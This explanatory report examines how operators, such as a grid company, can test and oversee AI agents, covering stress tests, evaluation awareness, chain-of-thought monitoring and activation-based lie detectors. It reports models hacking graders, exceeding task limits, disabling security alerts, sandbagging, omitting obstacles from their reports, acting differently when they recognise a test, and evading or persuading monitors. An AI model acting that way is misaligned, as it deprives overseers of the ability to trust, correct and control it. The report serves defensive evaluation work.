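Stress tests avoid much of this problem because the operator chooses which hours to test. An operator who suspects that the objectives diverge in shortages can run all 20 scarcity hours from last year and add simulated ones. A dispatcher that always sells to the neighbour in a shortage will fail the first test. If it does so only occasionally, the 3/*n* rule applies again, but to shortage hours alone. A hundred scarcity hours without a failure put the failure rate below about 3% of such hours, which is less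 than one hour in a year with 20 of them. A hundred hours picked at random from the whole year, also without a failure, would still be consistent with up to about 263 bad hours a year.

In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes building adversarial tests from failures in its own internal use. It reports that improving the results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is some evidence that the approach works outside toy examples.

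Such testing depends on somebody thinking of the right hours to test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, so that it learned to hack its way to good scores. On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the normal model, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by adding that it would receive a grade and putting a grader in plain view. For that model, the presence of a grader was equivalent to the 20 scarcity hours, and few testers would have guessed it in advance.

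Even a very good result on a well-designed test covers only a narrow range of situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stress test built on the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI planted a second flag (the string that proves success) in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a well-behaved model should leave it alone. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI warns that the test involves just two planted services in unusually difficult hacking exercises, so this result doesn't establish that Astra respects limits elsewhere. In a separate test with barriers such as access-denied errors, Astra tried to get round them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

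The drop to near zero looked like "whack-a-mole" to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped examine the transcripts of that incident. According to the publication Transformer, he thought OpenAI was fixing specific problems and leaving the underlying drives in place. OpenAI responds that it built several of the tests after training had finished and never trained Astra on traps made to resemble the planted flags. This is a reason to think that the improvement extends beyond the tests, but it does not show how far.

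### When a model recognises the test

Choosing better test situations doesn't help if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full emission controls only during the test. The cars passed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions when they measured exhaust on the road.

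Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. A language model can learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes this from mismatch, where a model takes the test for real work but the test doesn't resemble the model's later job. Better-chosen test situations fix mismatch, but they can make evaluation awareness worse. For example, a capable model may notice that a simulated evening on which every reserve unit fails at once is just what a tester would write.

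The simplest way to measure test awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts and nine models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers did somewhat better, and the models all guessed "test" too often. These scores show that a model can tell the difference when the question raises the possibility of a test, but not how often it considers that possibility unprompted in its work.

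To measure how often models recognise tests, researchers search the chain of thought for remarks that the situation looks like a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports awareness rates of 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model in reinforcement learning. Some models looked for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would accept. This method misses anything the model doesn't write down. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

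To see whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, Anthropic also examines the model's internal computation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour, both of which readers need to judge how far to trust the company's other results. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers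 believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### What recognition does to behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a written rule against covert actions before acting. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

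The tests were broad, covering more than 180 environments, but the training also led the models to remark more explicitly that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when researchers removed such remarks from the chain of thought and decreased when they inserted them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement therefore probably occurred because the models thought they were being tested. Nobody knows how much of it would remain if they believed the task was real.

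A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that a model can behave better when told it is being tested. peralice ran a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, with and without a line at the top identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

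Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares results from OpenAI's test of whether agents respect warnings with similar moments in anonymised records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real cases.

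The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially.

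The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Exame (2026) adds that the percentages count suspicion expressed in text, which doesn't prove that any model deliberately hid anything. Still, an operator trying to correct a test result for awareness would not know whether to raise or lower it. Rankings seem more reliable. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored higher on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. That helps a grid company choose between two products, but it doesn't establish that either is good enough.

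A cautious operator could count only the tests that the system didn't recognise. If a system passes 200 tests and recognises 180 of them, 20 remain as evidence, and the 3/*n* bound rises from 1.5% to 15%. But the operator must know which 180 to discard, which is very difficult if the system recognises tests without revealing it in its output.

Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Transformer quotes its conclusion that, because the model's awareness of being tested was so high, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" of alignment or of misalignment. Astra's written remarks about tests probably understate this awareness, since it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness, according to the OpenAI system card discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

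Redwood Research concludes that if a model often notices when it is being audited, and can plan to conceal its aims without a monitor flagging the plan, auditors shouldn't expect to catch it. Redwood suggests measuring those abilities directly and trusting a clean audit only as far as the model lacks them. This seems right, and it means that a clean result gives some assurance about a weaker model, but less about the frontier models that vendors are most eager to build on.

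A tester also cannot dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model recognized the test. AISI put Astra in a simulation of the summer's cyber incidents, where it wrote malicious code and invented identities to deceive developers. Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. But according to Transformer, AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task. An agent in a control room could likewise mistake a real emergency for a simulation.

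### Making tests harder to recognise

Most responses to evaluation awareness try to keep the system from recognizing that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making test environments similar to deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training, and suppressing the awareness itself. A grid company has little control over the training data of a model it buys, but it has better material than most organizations for building realistic tests.

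The most direct way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the simulation more realistic, but detail alone may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Deleting instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. A perfect copy of a control room would therefore achieve little if the agent received a request that no shift engineer would make. OpenAI also warns that an environment that one generation of models finds realistic may be obviously artificial to the next.

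Testers can replay real situations instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keeps the beginning of each, and has the new model continue. OpenAI did this with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. Because an agent may take steps that the earlier model never took, a separate language model has to simulate its tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the session isn't live.

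A grid company could replay a whole year from its archive of plant readings, including all 20 scarcity hours, but it would run into the same difficulty because recorded readings don't change in response to the dispatcher's actions. If the dispatcher empties the battery at five o'clock and the archive shows it full at six, the later readings no longer match the dispatcher's choices, and a simulator has to supply the rest of the evening. A dispatcher built on a language model might also recognise a famous storm from its training text.

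In shadow running, the new system receives the same live readings as the human operators, at the same time, and recommends actions. Only the humans' decisions take effect, and staff later compare them with the system's recommendations. Because the data are live, there is no staged scenario for the system to detect. The closest evidence on how much this helps is probably the comparison by Hsu and Arnesen, in which suspicion of a test was far rarer in real work but did not disappear. Shadow running can also be detectable in other ways. If the AI dispatcher orders a discharge and the next reading shows a full battery, the reading reveals that its orders have no effect. The operator can feed it a simulated charge level instead, but this reintroduces some simulation.

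Shadow running is also slow. A year of it supplies about 20 scarcity hours, and a clean record over 20 hours is still consistent with a 15% failure rate in such hours, or a higher one if the 20 hours fall on only a few evenings. The humans' decisions can be wrong too, so someone has to work out who was right each time the dispatcher and the shift engineer disagree. But reviewing the disagreements is worthwhile, because the operator can check whether they cluster in the hours when the vendor gains.

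OpenAI gets related evidence by monitoring its own staff's use of its models, where the models' actions take effect. It found that one agent had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. Testers would probably not have written that scenario. But the operator of a battery on a live grid would want to find such a misreading before the system's commands control the battery.

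The remaining approach changes the model instead of the test. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that is stronger when the model recognises a test, then suppress it while the model runs. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the rate at which the model wrote that it recognised a test fell from 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. If those figures are right, the model originally behaved well partly because it recognised the test. However, some of the new misbehaviour may come from the intervention itself, since suppressing activations can disturb a model in other ways.

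Evaluation awareness may not be a single thing that can be suppressed. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and found that the model sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated the request as a test of ability. An intervention that lowers awareness as one quantity could therefore make the model more or less compliant, depending on which interpretation it removes. The intervention also requires white-box access, so a grid company that rents its model over the internet would have to ask the developer to run the test.

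## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Once an agent is in service, people can monitor its real work instead of staging tests. For a language-model agent, this can include reading its chain of thought. If a grid agent calculates 700 megawatts of spare capacity but reports 1,200, the 700 figure may well appear in its chain of thought.

### How a monitor works

An agent can write far more in a day than anyone has time to read, so developers usually give the job to another model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. For the grid agent, the process would go roughly like this:

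1. The agent writes some reasoning, calls a tool (say, a query to the outage database), reads the result and writes more reasoning, until it submits its report.
2. Software saves the reasoning, the tool calls, the results and the report in order.
3. The monitor receives this record, along with a description of the agent's job and of what counts as a violation, such as reporting a different figure from the one it calculated.
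4. The monitor returns a score, perhaps from 0 to 10, and a short explanation.
5. If the score is above a threshold, software alerts a person, who reads the passage and decides what to do.

A monitor that runs after every step can stop an action before it takes effect. One that runs only at the end of the task uses less compute but may catch the action too late to stop it. At OpenAI, a monitoring system reads the chain of thought, triggers a security response to risky actions, and pages staff who can stop the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a similar system for outside customers' use of GPT-6 Astra. It covers all work in which the model calls tools, at "significant compute cost".

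In the Hugging Face incident, agents often wrote out their plans to fool the scorer, so reading that text promptly might have exposed the falsified records weeks earlier.

### Why the working can give a model away

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it does a limited amount of computation for each. Some tasks need a long series of steps, each depending on the last. To add up forty generating units and check each against the outage notices, for example, a model will usually have to keep intermediate results somewhere. The natural place is the text, which it reads back as it writes. It will probably do the task worse if it doesn't write these results down.

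The argument is weaker for short tasks, which a model may be able to finish without writing anything. It would also be weaker for a model that could do much more computation between tokens.

Even on a long task, a model only has to write down the steps it can't do without writing. The grid agent may need to write out its sum, but it can decide to report 1,200 instead of 700 in a single step, and its reason may never appear in the text. Monitoring for motives therefore assumes that the text reflects what drove the action, which the argument about long tasks doesn't establish. In this case, though, the monitor doesn't need the motive, because a sum of 700 followed by a report of 1,200 is suspicious enough.

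Reading the reasoning can also help identify why a figure is wrong. If the agent made up a battery site, the monitor can search the tool results and find no mention of it. If somebody planted an instruction in a maintenance note, the reasoning may mention that instruction. But if an intruder altered the plant readings before the agent saw them, the reasoning will look normal.

In AISI's simulation of the summer's cyber incidents, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking software outside its task, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Someone who read only the log would have seen that the model asked first and got an answer, but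 would have missed that it had grounds to doubt whether anyone had approved.

Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* adds that the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before exceeding them. Its actions alone could not have shown this recognition, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

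### What models leave out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they can ask a model a question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In April 2025 Anthropic ran this kind of test on two models. According to Exame, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the results gave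 people good reason to stop treating the chain of thought as a full account of a model's reasoning.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava disputed part of that reading in a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Suppose a hint points to answer C, and the model starts with C, finds a decent argument for it and stops there. That argument may have settled the answer, even though the model would never have started with C without the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, according to Exame. So the 25% figure doesn't mean that Claude made up its reasoning in the other 75% of cases.

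This correction is fair, but it is of limited help to an operator. Suppose someone plants a note requesting at least 1,200 megawatts, and the grid agent then finds reasons to count several doubtful units. Those reasons do produce the figure, so the text might pass as faithful on some measures. But the monitor still has no sign that the note influenced the agent.

A model can also leave out much of its reasoning and still write down the one line that reveals its deception. AISI uses a different term, monitorability, for how well monitors can catch a particular system. Monitorability is more useful for an operator to measure, and it seems to be declining.

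### Astra's control over its reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request. This looked encouraging for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text will presumably find it hard to keep incriminating content out of it.

Six months later, that reassurance no longer applied to OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the model more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to change its reasoning in some way. Financial Express reports that Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases when its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking just 1.7%.

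The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the researchers had asked for.

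Just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes made it write much less. An operator who announces the monitoring, perhaps to deter misbehaviour, may therefore have less reasoning to check.

OpenAI cautions against overreacting because the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and because Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's other alignment tests. These are fair points about how often Astra would try to evade a monitor unprompted, which nobody has measured well. But a monitor is meant to catch an agent when it does misbehave, so the agent's ability to evade the monitor matters more than its usual good conduct.

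OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography, in which a model conceals its real reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument about long tasks. However, Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. Either those attacks needed less written reasoning than expected, or the model did some of the work through the tool calls. A monitor could still have read those calls.

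The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. AISI is more measured, but its pre-release testing also indicates that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

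According to the GPT-6.2 card, the new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A grid agent would be doing the same thing if it submitted a capacity figure without mentioning that it couldn't get the outage notices. If the agent's reasoning mentions the missing notices, a monitor can spot the omission quite easily by comparing the reasoning with the report, which it couldn't do with the report alone.

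### When the reasoning made the monitor worse

A monitor can miss more violations when it is given a model's reasoning as well as its actions. In one security simulation, Britain's AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

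These figures come from Exame, which notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 37, with 7 misses before the monitor could read the reasoning and 19 after. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would then be roughly 12 to 53 percentage points, compared with 28 to 36 for a sample of 1,000. Even a sample of 37 would point to a real increase if the records were independent, but runs from a single simulation may resemble one another, which would make the result less certain.

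One possible explanation is that the reasoning persuaded the monitor. An agent that goes beyond its task may first write a plausible justification, for example that the user told it to use its best judgement. A monitor that sees only the action has to assess for itself whether the action was allowed, while one that also sees the justification may accept it.

The monitor might also have missed violations simply because it had more text to read. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. If the monitor still missed half the violations, length would be the likely cause.

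AISI is also concerned that a model and its monitor may fail on the same cases if they come from the same family. They may share training data and methods, and so classify similar behavior as normal. Suppose two monitors each miss 19% of violations. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 3.6% of violations (0.19 × 0.19). If they miss exactly the same violations, the figure stays at 19%.

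However, shared ancestry alone doesn't explain the increase, because the agent and the monitor were related in both conditions. It could explain the increase if related models agree more about reasons than about actions. GPT-6.2 Astra might then accept a justification because it resembles one the model would have written itself.

The obvious check is to give the same records to another developer's model, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

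It would also help to know how the false alarm rate changed, which Exame's account doesn't cover. A lower threshold might recover much of the loss if the reasoning made the monitor more lenient about all records, including honest ones, but it would help much less if the reasoning made violations look more like honest work.

Other studies favour reading the reasoning. Exame mentions tests published at the ICML conference in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. In an earlier OpenAI suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. OpenAI's baseline was weaker than AISI's, since a final answer gives a monitor much less information than a detailed log of actions. OpenAI also ran the suite before Astra existed.

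These results are compatible if reading the reasoning helps when it contains an admission but can hurt when it contains a good excuse. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This is a particular problem for the grid operator, because the action log shows the same report of 1,200 megawatts whether the agent calculated 1,200 or 700.

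One partial remedy is to run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and to raise an alarm if either pass flags the record. An excuse in the reasoning then can't cancel an alarm triggered by the actions alone. On AISI's records, this rule would have missed at most 19% of violations, and fewer if the second pass caught any that the first missed. However, it requires a second run and would probably raise more false alarms.

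### What an operator gets to read

Many operators can't use the full method because they never see the full reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. OpenAI protects the exact text because someone could use it to train a rival model that lacks the same safeguards. In an internal test, attempts to extract the protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones.

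OpenAI explains that the reasoning is especially valuable for training because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. An operator checking for deception wants it for the same reason. A summary is a poor substitute because it may omit the line where the sum comes to 700, and the operator has no original to check it against.

The developer can run a monitor on the full text, as OpenAI now does for Astra's tool use. Such a monitor might flag an agent that tries to disable a security control. But it may lack the information that certain power stations need six hours to start, or that an overstated figure would lead the control room to buy too little reserve. OpenAI also doesn't promise in its overview to tell customers when the monitor flags their agent. A grid company would have to arrange separately to be told about misleading capacity reports.

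The company can still monitor what it does see, which is usually the tool calls, the data that came back and the final report. It can give these to a model from a different developer, which reduces the risk that the monitor shares the agent's blind spots. If the agent's last query returned units adding up to 700 megawatts and the report gives 1,200, the monitor can detect the discrepancy without the chain of thought. The monitor will do worse when the agent runs dozens of queries and then adds up the figures in its hidden reasoning. The company could require the agent to do all its arithmetic through a calculator tool, so that the log contains the sum.

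A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save every word of the reasoning. The agent may be less capable, but an older or weaker model could also be easier to monitor. Of the three OpenAI models in the control test, the newer ones were much better at shaping their chains of thought. Three models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule, so the company would want to test its own model with violations it had planted.

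None of this applies to the numerical systems at the lower Purdue levels, which don't write out any reasoning. The capacity forecaster turns readings into a number, and a battery dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning turns the state of the grid into a command. A vendor may add a language model that explains the dispatcher's decisions in plain English, but that model would be describing another program's output after the fact. It could write that the battery discharged "to protect local supply" when the dispatcher had only been responding to the price, and monitoring the explanation would not reveal how the dispatcher had reached its decision.

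## Lie detectors that read internal activations

A language model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, even when it doesn't write out its reasoning. If the grid agent calculates 700 megawatts of spare capacity but reports 1,200, its activations may contain a trace of the lower figure, or of the mismatch between the two. Researchers commonly look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

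### How a probe works

To build a lie detector of this kind, researchers typically go through five steps:

1. They ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to lie, and save both sets of answers.
2. They choose one of the model's layers and record its activations at each token. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, this gives a list of 5,376 numbers per token. Call the list *h*.
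3. They fit a classifier *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). The term *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the products, *b* shifts the total, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the deceptive answers and close to 0 for the honest ones.
4. For a new answer, they compute *p* at each token and take the average.
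5. They run the probe on ordinary answers, which they presume to be honest, and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, often 1%, score above it.

The language model itself doesn't change at any point.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (1, 2) and (2, 1) for two honest answers and (3, 4) and (4, 3) for two deceptive ones. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the fit gives *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −5. For the honest answers, *w*·*h* + *b* is −2, so *p* is about 0.12, and for the deceptive ones it is 2, so *p* is about 0.88.

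The grid agent now writes a three-token report with the activations (2, 2), (4, 4) and (3, 5). The three values of *p* are 0.27, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.72. This score is closer to those of the deceptive examples than to those of the honest ones, but whether it triggers the alarm depends on the threshold. If the operator runs the probe on 1,000 routine reports and ten of them score above 0.80, then a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 0.80, and the suspicious report does not trigger the alarm.

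The fitting algorithm can use any difference between the two groups of examples, whether or not it relates to lying. If the deceptive answers also happened to be more formal, *w* could end up measuring formality.

### The first strong results, and a correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using examples of instructed honesty and deception. They then tested it on cases where the model deceives without being told to, including role-play and the concealed trades in the insider-trading scenario described earlier. On the role-play set, they reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

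In *Did you lie?*, an AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by setting the threshold as the released code does, which appears to differ from the method as described. The code pools the tokens of all the ordinary answers and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the token scores. The described method first averages the scores within each answer, then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. With the threshold set by the described method, recall on the role-play set fell to 73.2%. The fall in recall means that this threshold was higher, so the original one had presumably flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

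A detector that catches nearly three quarters of lies at that rate would still be useful if it worked as well on lies unlike those in the test.

### Near-perfect scores that don't carry over

Later work suggests that it often doesn't hold. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 with three kinds of deception: false answers that the model was instructed to give to factual questions, deceptive characters in role-play, and statements that contradict beliefs the model expresses elsewhere. On the factual lies, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 when the test answers resembled the training answers. The results for the 27B model show how the probes performed when the test answers differed from the training answers.

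| Probe trained on | Tested on factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.147 is much worse than guessing, because the probe usually gives the honest answer the higher score. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix this, because the probe would then fail on factual lies, and nobody knows in advance which kind of deception a system will produce.

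Kumar also asked the models to answer in styles such as a pirate, a robot or a poet. The largest model followed these instructions most faithfully, and its probe fell to an average AUROC of 0.485, about chance. Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the probes' training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the new styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data, not from how models encode deception.

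That conclusion is only partly convincing for the 27B model, because the second experiment also used a different layer. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore came from the choice of layer, and the varied training added about 0.06. The experiment varied only the style of the answers, so it did not test whether varied training would help with an unfamiliar kind of deception.

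One of Kumar's checks casts doubt on whether the probes detect lies, even when they score well. Models don't always obey an instruction to lie, and between 29 and 41% of the supposedly deceptive factual answers were true. A probe that detected lies should score these like honest answers. But the 27B model's probe separated them from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for the false answers.

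The model had been told to lie when it gave both the true and the false answers, so the probe may be detecting that instruction, or the state it puts the model in, regardless of what the model then writes. That state may be an intention to deceive, which would be worth monitoring for, but Kumar thinks the identical scores favour the simpler explanation.

A detector that picks up instructions to lie might help the grid company catch an intruder who plants an order to falsify the report. But if the agent learned in training to overstate capacity, the detector would have no instruction to detect.

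### Test models with verified hidden beliefs

To test whether a detector works on lies learned in training, researchers need a model that has learned to lie and whose beliefs they can establish. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. By that definition, a model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the ​sky is green or learned the sentence as a reflex. The team surveyed seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

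Even with an ordinary model, the label can be shaky. In one of Anthropic's settings for testing lie detectors, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user wants to misuse the answer. This is a lie only if Claude knows the right answer. Cooney and colleagues had a model without refusal training check the question set behind a setting of this kind, and it flagged about 30% of the questions as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. (They found few outright errors in the labels of Anthropic's own version.)

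They therefore trained 13 new test models, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. One behaviour was a secret belief about the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine verb endings, but it denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. On new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, models based on the older Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. Models that secretly underperformed on maths questions in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar questions.

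Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on these models and on instructed lies about trivia. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained models with hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
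| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's probabilities for yes and no on 50 irrelevant follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Reasoning and answer, read by GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two base models | 0.82 |

Across 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had found a similar trend on a smaller scale in *Caught in the Act*, where probes performed at chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters and exceeded 90% accuracy on some larger reasoning models.

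On the trained models, however, the Apollo-style probe had a very low balanced accuracy of 0.52. If it passed 99% of honest answers, for example, it caught only about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC on these models was 0.75, well above chance, so its scores did contain some information. The threshold, which was set using ordinary traffic, was wrong for this kind of answer, and an operator would have had no labelled lies to correct it with.

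To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret as a written instruction. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions were at chance here too, so they seem unable to detect this type of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model weakened the probe's signal, even though the researchers trained a fresh probe for every test model.

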